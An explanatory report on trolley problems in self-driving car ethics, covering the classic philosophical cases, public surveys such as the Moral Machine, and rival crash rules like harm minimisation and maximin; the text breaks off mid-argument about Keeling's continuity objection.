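# Trolley problems in self-driving car ethics, and how repeated risk decisions can produce inequality

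## What are trolley problems, and why were they applied to self-driving cars?

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when a person may cause one death to prevent several others. It is named after a set of imagined stories about a runaway tram, or trolley. Since the early 2010s, philosophers, psychologists and engineers have adapted these stories to ask what a self-driving car should do when someone will get hurt whatever it does. A second question is how small differences in risk add up over many trips. The same software can drive every car in a fleet, so a slight preference in that software about who should face more danger is repeated on every trip, and the same people may bear the extra risk each time.

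### The driver, the surgeon and the man on the footbridge

Trolley problems began as an aside in an essay about abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one man on the second, and the tram will kill whoever is on the track it takes. Foot expected her readers to agree at once that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared the driver with a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages, who can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This also trades one life for five, but most people find it appalling. Foot took a second pair of examples from medicine. Doctors may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of the dose, and let the one patient who needs all of it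 die, but they may not kill someone to obtain spare parts for other patients.

Foot considered two explanations for the difference. The first was the doctrine of double effect, from Catholic moral thought, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though he may not aim at it. The driver only foresees a death, while the judge needs one to save the five. Foot had once found this convincing but now preferred another explanation. She argued that people have negative duties not to injure others and positive duties to help them, and that the negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody on either track, so he faces two negative duties and should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one man to help five, which would violate the stricter duty.

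The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the puzzle its name and most of its familiar details. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) retold the medical example with a brilliant transplant surgeon who has five dying patients, two in need of a lung, two of a kidney and one of a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up and declines to be a donor. Everybody Thomson asked said that the tram driver may turn the tram but the surgeon may not cut up the young man.

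Thomson then changed one detail of the tram story to test Foot's explanation. The driver has fainted, and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. This bystander can do nothing and let five people die, or throw the switch and kill one. Foot's view seems to require that killing one is worse than letting five die, which would mean the bystander must leave the switch alone. Thomson thought the bystander was allowed to throw it.

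Her other famous case takes place on a footbridge over the track, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man into its path. This would also kill one person and save five, but the people Thomson asked said it would not be permissible. Her own explanation had two parts. The bystander redirects an existing danger from five people to one, and he does so by turning a trolley, which in itself wrongs nobody. Pushing a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he is unhurt. The surgeon's case fails on the first part, because killing the young man would not redirect to him the organ failure that threatens the five patients.

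Thomson considered a simpler explanation, that the surgeon and the pusher use a person as a means, but gave it up because of another variant. In it, the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one man's body. The bystander then needs his victim just as the surgeon does, yet Thomson still thought he was permitted to turn the trolley. According to Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a 2023 collection he edited, she later decided that the bystander is not permitted to throw the switch. Several of the book's contributors think her original view was right.

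The method matters more for the rest of this report than any of the solutions. Each pair of stories keeps the numbers at one death against five and changes how the death comes about. If only the number of deaths mattered, people would judge the driver, the bystander, the surgeon and the pusher the same way. They don't, so either something besides the numbers matters morally or many people are mistaken.

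### One case, or a puzzle about two

In everyday use, "the trolley problem" means any one of these stories. Philosophers tend to use the term more strictly. Lillehammer explains that the problem arises only when we compare two examples with the same resulting harm and find that most people judge them differently. Here, a trolley case is one imagined situation in which harm is unavoidable, the outcomes are known and an agent chooses who suffers. The trolley problem is the puzzle of why people make opposite moral judgments about similar trolley cases. A car maker wants a verdict on a case, and could in principle reach one without solving the puzzle.

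*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) gives the most exact definition of a trolley problem for cars. In such a problem, the car must choose between two actions and knows what each will lead to. Each action distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and neither action satisfies the interests of all of them.

These conditions exclude cases where the car can brake in time, because harm is avoidable. They also exclude cases where the car is sliding on ice and no longer responds to steering, because there is no choice to make even if harm is certain. And they exclude cases where the pedestrian might jump clear, because the outcome is unknown. Foot knew that requiring a known outcome is artificial. She remarked that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold on the tunnel wall and cling on while the tram went by. She deliberately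 set this uncertainty aside to see whether the distinction between aiming at a death and foreseeing it mattered in its own right. The limit of two options is less fundamental. According to Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, it mainly keeps the discussion manageable.

### From tracks to roads

In 2010 Google announced that it had been testing seven automated cars on public roads, over more than 140,000 miles. Moral dilemmas for such cars soon followed. The lecture slides *Risk Management* (Goodall, 2017) list one for each year from 2012 to 2016, starting with one from a *New Yorker* piece by Gary Marcus. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, and Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, did much to turn these examples into a subject of study.

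Lin wrote for the general public first. In *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars* (2013), published in *Wired*, he described a car on a narrow road that detects an imminent head-on crash with a school bus. The car swerves into a ditch or a tree and kills its owner. Lin thought this was probably the right thing to do because there were some thirty children on the bus. But it bothered him that the owner had never agreed to it, and he asked whether buyers should be able to look at such settings before they get in. Later that year, in *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, he explained the switch and footbridge cases to readers of *The Atlantic* and argued that cars might face similar no-win situations.

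Unlike the tram stories, the school bus case and many other car versions put the passenger at risk, and that passenger may also have paid for the car. Foot's driver was never in danger. The philosopher Jason Millar's version is the simplest. As the blog post *The Tunnel Problem* retells it, a child blocks the mouth of a road tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or hit the tunnel wall and kill its passenger.

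Goodall (2014) approached the question as an engineer and first had to address the objection that a good enough car would never crash. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, he gives the example of a car waiting at a red light, with queued traffic on every side, as a distracted truck driver is about to hit it from behind. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the car could not escape. Handing control back to a human would not solve the problem either. Goodall notes that, at 100 km/h, American highway designers allow a driver 200 to 400 metres, or roughly seven to fourteen seconds, to take in an unusual situation and respond. Those figures are generous and meant for complicated manoeuvres, but many crashes give far less warning, so he concluded that the computer would probably still be in control when the collision came.

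Goodall's main example, adapted from Marcus, is a two-lane bridge on which an oncoming bus veers into the car's lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving no other vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash involving both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus returns to its lane. That is unlikely, and if the bus doesn't return, the two vehicles collide more severely than they would head-on. This isn't strictly a trolley case, because the outcome of the third option is uncertain, and Goodall says the car can only predict the outcome of any option. The literature on self-driving cars has mixed certain and uncertain examples from the beginning, often calling both trolley problems.

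Basl and Behrends observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that the question of how to program cars for accidents has dominated both public and academic discussion. Psychologists began surveying the public about such crashes, and philosophers disagreed about whether the comparison with trolleys helped at all. Nyholm (2023) describes that dispute in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*.

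### The girl, the grandmother and the programmer

In Lin's starkest example, published in 2015, a self-driving car cannot stop in time to avoid an eight-year-old girl ahead to its left and an 80-year-old woman ahead to its right. It will kill both if it keeps straight on, but only one if it swerves towards her. Swerving is therefore better, but counting deaths doesn't settle which way to swerve, because one person dies either way.

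Many people lean towards sparing the girl, who has most of her life ahead of her, and Lin allowed that the older woman might agree. But he thought either choice was wrong if it was based on age. He argued that age is no more relevant than race or religion to who should survive a crash, and the code of ethics of a leading engineers' institute prohibits discrimination on any of these grounds. He was also dissatisfied with refusing to choose, which means two deaths instead of one, and with choosing at random, which leaves a life to chance when there may be reasons worth considering.

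Lin used the case to argue that a car needs crash optimisation as well as the ability to avoid crashes. Crash optimisation means programming a car to choose the least bad outcome when it cannot avoid a collision. An instruction to prefer one kind of collision is also an instruction about what to hit, and Lin pointed out that this closely resembles a weapon's rule for selecting targets.

We rarely blame human drivers who make the same choice. Lin's *Atlantic* article relies a good deal on this contrast between drivers and programmers. Drivers who swerve the wrong way in a split second act on instinct, so we may forgive them. Programmers have time to think, so they carry more responsibility for a bad result, and what would have been a reflex begins to look premeditated. Goodall's 2014 paper makes a similar point in more practical terms. The car reads its sensors in the moment, but the logic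 that turns those readings into a decision may be months or years old. Programmers can't avoid the dilemma by leaving it out of the code, because the car will still do something when the moment arrives.

The contrast shows that it is fair to ask somebody for reasons, but it doesn't show which way the car should go. It is also easy to overstate, because the programmer has never heard of this girl or this woman and is writing a rule for a type of situation, which is closer to legislating than to planning a murder.

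### How the software picks a path

Roughly speaking, a self-driving car's software first turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. It then predicts where those objects will go. Both steps involve uncertainty. In an example from Goodall's 2016 paper, the software estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that the car's blind spot is clear.

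Next the software generates a set of possible paths for the coming few seconds, such as holding the lane, braking, or braking while moving left. It scores each path with a cost function, a formula that rates factors such as risk, progress and comfort, and picks the path with the best score. Comparing and picking paths in this way is called trajectory planning. The car follows the chosen path for a fraction of a second, then takes new readings and starts again. Some newer systems use a neural network trained to do several of these jobs at once, which makes the stages harder to tell apart. Either way, the result is a driving policy, the rules or learned behaviour that determine what every car running the same software does in a given situation.

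Goodall's 2014 paper gives what he calls a primitive form of the scoring formula:

$$f(X)=\sum_{x\in X} s(x)\,P(x\mid X)$$

*X* stands for the possible outcomes of a path. The software multiplies the severity, *s*, of each outcome *x* by its probability if the car takes that path, and then adds up the results. A lower total means a safer path.

Each product in that sum is a risk, meaning the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. Goodall (2016) discusses a Google patent with illustrative figures for a car that might change lanes to get a better view of a traffic light. Hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so its risk is 100,000 × 0.00001 = 1. Being struck from behind by another vehicle has a severity of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, so its risk is 10,000 × 0.0003 = 3. On these figures, the less severe collision should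 weigh more heavily in the car's decision.

According to Goodall, working out the possible outcomes and their probabilities is the hardest part technically, and the severity function *s* is the hardest part morally. Lin's example shows why. Each swerve leads to one death with a probability of one, so its score is the severity of that death. The two swerves score the same unless someone has assigned different severities to the girl's death and the grandmother's.

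## What have surveys built on trolley cases found?

Somebody has to choose the severities in a formula like Goodall's, and in 2015 psychologists began asking the public about them. Most of their surveys use trolley cases, in which participants read about a crash or look at a picture of one and decide what the car should do. Large majorities want the car to save the greater number. It is less clear whether people think the car should also consider who the victims are, because their answers change a good deal with the wording of the question.

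### Approving of one car and buying another

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) began this line of work with *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Science* the following year. They ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in total. All were U.S. residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid 25 cents each.

In the opening survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated the ideal car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of deaths), and their median answer was 85. When another 451 people considered saving between 1 and 100 pedestrians, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

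People were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save others than to call the sacrifice moral. A further 259 people imagined themselves in the car with someone else. Even when that person was a family member, they rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. But when they rated their likelihood of buying each kind of car out of 100, the median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and their relative. In another survey, 267 people had 100 points to divide among different algorithms. They gave an algorithm that kills its own passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

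Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone is tempted to free-ride on everyone else. Each buyer is safest if their own car protects them and everyone else's spares pedestrians. Governments often solve such problems by making the better behaviour compulsory, so the researchers asked about regulation in their last two surveys. Among 376 people, average support for a law requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. Among 393 others, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might increase deaths overall if it deterred people from using a technology that prevents far more crashes than it causes.

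That conclusion relies heavily on the purchase ratings. People rated an imaginary product just after reading about it killing them, and Bonnefon and colleagues thought that opinion might shift as the subject became familiar. Also, a passenger who hails a driverless taxi doesn't choose its settings. The difference between the two cars' ratings is more informative than either rating alone, since many people dislike the idea of any driverless car. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, report that 57% of adults across 29 countries were uncomfortable about riding in one.

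### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 a group that included Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan opened a website called the Moral Machine, which turned the same sort of question into a game. In the game, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. One picture shows who will die if the car stays on course, another shows who will die if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

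The site drew groups of one to five victims from 20 characters, including a baby, a homeless person, a criminal, athletes, executives, a dog and a cat. Each session had 13 scenarios. Twelve tested six attributes, with two scenarios each for species, number, age, sex, physical fitness and social status. The thirteenth was completely random. Throughout the session, the site also randomly varied whether saving a group required the car to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This design allowed about 26 million possible scenarios.

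To separate the nine attributes, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a standard technique for studying choices between options that differ in several ways at once. Because the site assigned the attributes at random, differences in, say, legality should average out when we compare younger groups with older ones. In its simplest form, the effect of age is the difference between two proportions:

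$$\Delta P=\frac{\text{younger groups spared}}{\text{younger groups shown}}-\frac{\text{older groups spared}}{\text{older groups shown}}$$

The result was 0.49, which means that visitors spared the younger group about three times in four, since a younger group always faced an older one in these scenarios. The figure is an average over people as well as scenarios, so it doesn't show how many people hold a preference or how strongly they hold it. A small effect for sex, for example, could mean that a few visitors always saved women, or that nearly everybody did so but only when the two groups were otherwise similar.

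Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare pedestrians crossing legally rather than jaywalkers. Their weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course over swerving.

Four of the nine attributes are personal traits that might matter for inequality. The age scenarios set children, adults and elderly people against one another. The status analysis compared executives with homeless people. The fitness scenarios ranged from "large" men and women to athletes, and the sex scenarios matched each female character with her male counterpart. On average, visitors favoured young people, executives, fit people and women. Age had by far the largest effect. Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. Of the human characters, visitors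 spared the criminal least often, followed by the old woman, the old man and the homeless person.

The strength of these preferences varied between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their pattern of nine effects. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places with French ties. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where visitors also gave more weight to sparing women and the fit. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores from the project's website, which range from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with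 the strongest. For sparing the young, China scores 0.10, Japan 0.28, the United States 0.63 and Mexico 0.68. A low score means only that the preference is weaker than in other countries, so Chinese visitors may still have favoured the young.

The preference for sparing high-status people was stronger in countries with more unequal incomes, with a rank correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries. Awad and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. If a car maker set severities from local opinion, homeless people would tend to get less protection where incomes were already more unequal.

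The sample was very large but self-selected. Most visitors who filled in a questionnaire about themselves were men, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. Older visitors also preferred to spare the young, as did every other subgroup that Awad and colleagues examined, so the sample's youth doesn't seem to explain that preference. When they reweighted the American answers to match census figures for age, sex, income and education, only the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians changed direction or rank. Reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who play a game about car crashes and people who don't.

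### When equal treatment is an option

The game gave players no option to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this was why players seemed to favor discrimination. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two questionnaires. One made participants choose between, for instance, a car that kills men to save women and a car that does the reverse. The other added a third option, that the car should treat the lives of men and women equally.

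The forced-choice results closely matched the Moral Machine's overall pattern, with 87.7% choosing to save women over men. When the third answer was available, 97.9% chose it. These figures are compatible if most people would rather not consider sex at all, but would use it to break a tie if they had to.

People may have chosen the answer about ignoring personal features because it didn't mention killing, so Bigman and Gray reworded it in a follow-up with 843 Americans. The new version said that the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Most people still chose it for sex, fitness and status. Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people would rather allow a car that considers only features of the situation, such as how many people are at risk, than one that also considers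 traits such as age and sex.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that a visitor who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it throughout the game, and that if millions had done so, the age effect would have vanished. They also thought the third answer still sounded too attractive, since the same policy could be described as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Even Bigman and Gray's milder rewording had cut support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

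Awad and colleagues also had unpublished evidence from sliders that visitors could set after a session to show how much each attribute should count. The midpoint meant that it shouldn't count at all. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for sex and fitness. It was not the most common for age, where most people favoured the young. Social status was the only attribute on which the slider answers clearly contradicted the choices in the game. People had spared executives over homeless people, then said that status should make no difference. Awad and colleagues suggest that the game had picked up an implicit bias that players would not want cars to act on. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled some answers towards that position.

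Bigman returned to the question five years later with two new colleagues. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) argues that "equal treatment" is too vague to program. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside it, ignoring their sex rules out one reason for swerving but doesn't determine whether the car should swerve. The car needs another rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between the two. The researchers offered 102 people each of these rules as the third answer in cases about sex, status and age. Overall, participants chose the impartial answer 68% of the time. They chose it most often when it meant staying on course (76%), followed by choosing at random (67%) and alternating (61%).

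| Trait | Game on the Moral Machine site | Commonest slider setting, Awad and colleagues | Ignore the trait, Bigman and Gray, follow-up | Impartial answer, Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women favoured | No difference | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Fitness | Fit people favoured | No difference | 88.8% | Not tested |
| Social status | Executives favoured | No difference | 84.7% | 73.5% |
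| Age | Young strongly favoured | Favour the young | 61.1% | 41.2% |

The dispute is nearly settled for sex, fitness and status, which most people want cars to ignore when surveys let them say so. It remains open for age. The 41% comes from a small sample, but those participants had to accept a definite rule under which a child might die, and the slider results are consistent with it.

The impartial rule people favour most is that the car always stays on course. This rule ignores everyone's traits, but it gives the person already in the car's path no chance of being spared, and Paulo and colleagues accept that this isn't equality in the sense of equal chances. If some groups are in the path of cars more often than others, more of their members will die under this rule.

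An Australian survey found random choice more popular. Rafiee (2025), in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, described six crashes and their legal implications, and a random choice was the most common answer in five. The exception was a case in which the car could injure a motorcyclist in full protective gear instead of killing someone. Rafiee gives no sample size, and he worded the random option as a choice only among "justified" outcomes, which sounds better than tossing a coin.

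### Blame, children and who is in the way

The most careful evidence on context comes from Sweden. In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,317 people who, as a group, resembled the Swedish population in age, sex and education, and collected 12,815 choices. In the scenario, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car, which can either continue and hit the rock, killing everyone inside, or swerve and kill the pedestrians in the other lane. Each participant judged up to ten combinations of one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians.

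Habla and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of three versions of the story. When the pedestrians were adults on a proper crossing, 78% of choices spared them rather than the passengers. The share fell to 61% when the adults were crossing against a red light, and rose to 89% when the pedestrians were ten-year-old children.

Only 20% of the Swedish participants chose to minimise deaths every time, although about two thirds of all choices saved the larger group where one group was larger. Habla and colleagues used a statistical model of the choices and found that the average participant required a large benefit before the car could kill any pedestrian. The car had to save about four passengers to justify killing one adult on a crossing, two to justify killing a jaywalker and six to justify killing a child. Beyond that threshold, in the version with adults on a crossing, one more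 passenger counted about the same as one more pedestrian.

These answers seem inconsistent with the American ones. Only 23% of Bonnefon's participants would sacrifice a passenger for one pedestrian, while the average Swedish participant would sacrifice three. One likely reason is that the two surveys initially put different people in danger. In the American cases, the car was heading for the pedestrians and would kill its passenger if it swerved. In the Swedish ones, it was heading for the rock and would kill the pedestrians if it swerved. Both sets of participants may have been reluctant to redirect the danger towards someone who was safe. That can't fully explain the difference, because visitors to the Moral Machine showed only a faint preference for staying on course. Nationality and wording may also have played a part. Since swerving always killed the pedestrians in the Swedish survey,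 we can't tell from its results how much participants cared about pedestrians and how much they disliked swerving.

These findings matter to anyone who wants to derive the severity function from a survey, because Goodall's formula gives each outcome a single severity regardless of how the car causes it. The survey answers suggest that people also care about who was in the way, who broke the rules and whether the car had to turn towards its victim.

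### From what people prefer to what cars should do

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2023), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, distinguish methodological from normative criticisms of the Moral Machine. A better questionnaire could answer only the methodological ones. Even if a survey established what most people prefer, getting from that to a rule for cars would require a further assumption that a majority's preference makes the rule right, or at least gives a government or a company the authority to impose it.

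People's preference for a rule doesn't seem to make the rule right. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that forced visitors to choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would think that justified building racist cars. Anyone who agrees must have a reason for excluding race that doesn't come from the survey, and that reason may also apply to homelessness or age.

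The claim about authority deserves more sympathy, because self-driving cars put people at risk who never chose to ride in one. Awad and colleagues argue that such decisions shouldn't be left to engineers or ethicists alone. But Bonnefon's participants approved of the self-sacrificing car, wouldn't buy it and opposed a law requiring it, so a government that wanted to follow public opinion would have to decide which of these answers counted. Many people may not want the car to decide at all. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, in which people preferred to leave such choices to a human driver rather than an AI.

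In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a way to combine millions of answers into one rule. They would use each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives each attribute, then average the weights. The car would use the average to score each possible outcome and choose the best. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined what this averaging does to people who disagree with the majority.

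They model a population with two groups, each of which agrees internally. The minority makes up a share α of the population. An angle φ measures how far the two groups' priorities differ, from 0° if they are identical to 180° if they are exactly opposed. In this model, the minority gets its way in a fraction β/φ of the cases on which the groups disagree, where β is the angle between the majority's priorities and the average:

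$$\tan\beta=\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

A minority of 30% wins fewer of the disputes the more it disagrees with everyone else. When φ, the angle that measures this disagreement, is small, the minority wins close to 30% of them, which seems fair. It wins about 26% at 90° and only about 13% at 150°.

That result assumes everyone answers honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can exaggerate its position until the average matches its real priorities exactly. In any stable state of the model, where neither group gains by changing its answer, the majority wins every dispute. Real groups are less uniform and visitors to a website are unlikely to coordinate, so the result about honest answers is more worrying in practice. Picking a person at random and following his or her priorities would remove any reason to exaggerate, but Feffer and colleagues think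 this method also has serious faults.

The people who are outvoted when answers are averaged may not be the people harmed by the result. If the average favoured executives over homeless people, a rule based on it could harm homeless people even if all of them and most executives opposed it. The result also depends on what counts as a voter. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the Moral Machine's data to study collective decisions and treats each of 137 countries as one voter, which gives small countries an equal say but hides disagreement within each country.

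Researchers also use the averages to test language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on 10,000 scenarios of the same kind and measures each model's alignment by how close its nine effects come to the human ones. A model with a perfect score would favour executives over homeless people, a preference the human players rejected when they set their sliders.

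Awad and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, claim less for their data than some of its users do. In a note on their method, they write that they do not endorse valuing some people above others or suggest that cars should do so. They say that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as "the final word on societal preferences", and that public preferences needn't be the main basis for policy. They want officials to know what the public expects, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules offend them. Their example is a German ethics commission's rule against using age or other personal features. They warn that officials will have to explain this rule when a car kills a child to spare someone older, but they don't say that Germany should drop it.

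That is a modest and defensible use of a survey, but predicting public anger would require asking about cases that resemble real crashes. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios made every death certain and every character's age and status obvious, though no real car could know these things. Bonnefon and colleagues had mentioned a more realistic case, in which a car might hit a wall to avoid a motorcyclist because its passenger is more likely to survive than the motorcyclist. Surveys about risk in ordinary traffic have since asked such questions.

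Some researchers would give the public's answers a larger role, but only after checking them. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" method that combines lay people's intuitions with expert judgement. The experts would presumably keep the preference for saving more lives and discard the preference for saving executives, and they would need a moral argument for treating the two differently.

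## Which rules for unavoidable crashes have philosophers defended?

Philosophers have tried to supply such moral arguments, but they defend rules that conflict even in a simple crash. Most accept that a car should usually do as little harm as it can. They disagree about which considerations can override that aim, such as fairness to the person at greatest risk, the safety of bystanders or the fault of whoever caused the danger.

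A blog post about one of these rules, Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), describes four pedestrians who stumble into the road from behind a parked car, too close for a self-driving car to stop. If the car brakes in its lane, it will probably kill them. If it swerves into a wall, it will probably kill its one passenger. More of the rules give different answers if the car could also hit a bystander on the pavement instead. The table shows each person's chance of survival, and its last column adds up everyone's chance of dying. All the figures are invented.

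| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Each of the four pedestrians | Bystander | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 3.82 |
| Hit the wall | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Mount the pavement | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.02 |

### The least harm overall

A car that minimises total harm would mount the pavement, because that option has the fewest expected deaths. Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars*, argue that self-interested people should want every car to follow this rule. If buyers chose their own settings, they would face the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues described. Even buyers who would accept some risk for others, provided others did the same, would eventually switch to cars that protect their passengers whatever the harm to others. Gogoll and Müller would therefore make one setting compulsory.

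They choose harm minimisation because nobody knows what position he or she will occupy in a future crash. The economist John Harsanyi had used similar reasoning about how a society should share out its goods. If there are *N* positions, a person has an equal chance of occupying each, and *U*<sub>i</sub> is how well the person in position *i* fares, then the person's expected outcome is

$$EU=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N}\,U_i$$

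This is also the average outcome, so the option that is best on average is also best for someone with an equal chance of being anyone involved. In the example with six people, that person would have about a 36% chance of surviving if the car brakes and about an 83% chance under either of the other manoeuvres.

The same argument seems to justify Thomson's surgeon in killing his healthy visitor for organs. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a "survival lottery", in which a computer randomly picks someone to be killed whenever that person's organs could save two or more patients. Everyone would have a better chance of a long life, yet most people find the scheme appalling. Hübner and White (2018) use this comparison to criticise Gogoll and Müller, who had left open whether pedestrians should count among the people whose harm a car minimises. Hübner and White point out that the argument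 gives no reason to leave pedestrians out, since we are as likely to be on the pavement as anywhere else.

Adding up harms causes another difficulty when the harms are very unequal. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, describes a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or start a rock slide that will destroy a thousand parked cars. He thinks the driver should start the slide, however much the cars are worth. His version of harm minimisation therefore ignores harms that are trivial compared with the worst one at stake. This fixes the rule for property damage and minor injuries, but it doesn't help the bystander, whose life is worth as much as anyone's.

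Tobey Scharding, a business ethicist, objects to deciding by numbers alone. *Recognize Everyone's Interests* (2021) argues that killing the smaller group just because it is smaller fails to respect the humanity of the people in it. Scharding's own rule gives weight to everyone's interest in surviving, so the car will probably kill fewer people but doesn't have to. A lottery weighted by numbers would have this effect. If the car had to choose between braking and hitting the wall, it could pick one of the five people at risk at random and do what was best for that person, which would protect the pedestrians 80% of the time. The pedestrians could object that one time in five, the car would probably kill all four of them to save one passenger.

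### The person with the worst prospects

Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, also asks what self-interested people would agree to if they didn't know who they would be, but he arrives at a different rule, maximin, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Maximin chooses the option whose worst-off person fares best. Rawls thought people would use it if they chose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in it. Leben measures how well a person fares by their probability of survival.

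In the procedure Philosophical Disquisitions describes, the car first finds the lowest survival probability under each manoeuvre. In the example, these are 0.05 for braking, 0.01 for the wall and 0.04 for the pavement. The car then picks the manoeuvre with the highest of these figures, so it brakes. If manoeuvres tie, the car ignores the tied values and compares the next lowest. If they still tie, it chooses at random.

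Braking leads to nearly four expected deaths, compared with about one from swerving into the wall. The car would still brake if there were forty pedestrians, with about 38 expected deaths, because each pedestrian would still have a 0.05 chance of surviving. But if the passenger's chance of surviving the wall rose from 0.01 to 0.06, the car would swerve into it.

Whether the number of victims can affect the car's choice depends on how the masking works. Suppose braking would leave four people with a 0.05 chance of survival, and hitting the wall would leave one person with the same chance. If the car masks every 0.05 at once, only 0.99s remain, so it chooses between the two options at random. If it masks one person's value at a time, the next lowest value is 0.05 for braking and 0.99 for the wall, so it hits the wall and spares the four. Philosophers call the one-at-a-time version leximin,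 and Geoff Keeling interprets Leben's rule this way.

Leben has two replies to people who find the rule's verdicts hard to accept. He says that someone who didn't know whether they would be the passenger or a pedestrian might well prefer maximin, and that any rule will have some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The second reply is true but doesn't help us choose between rules. Leben (2019) gives a fuller defence in *Ethics for Robots*, where he argues that morality developed to get self-interested creatures to cooperate, so we should judge a moral rule by how well it solves that problem rather than by how well it matches our intuitions. He thinks maximin solves it best. But Gogoll and Müller also start from a cooperation problem between self-interested people, and they argue for minimising harm.

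The two sides disagree about how a person should choose behind the veil. Rawls denied that people there could assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy, which makes caution look sensible. But in the crash, we know there are four pedestrians and one passenger. It's hard to see why a self-interested person would accept a 36% chance of survival when 83% was available.

Keeling makes a more technical criticism in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). It draws on continuity, a standard assumption about rational preference. If *A* is worse than *B* and *B* is worse than *C*, there should be some probability *p* at which a gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as having *B* for certain:

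$$pA+(1-p)C\sim B$$

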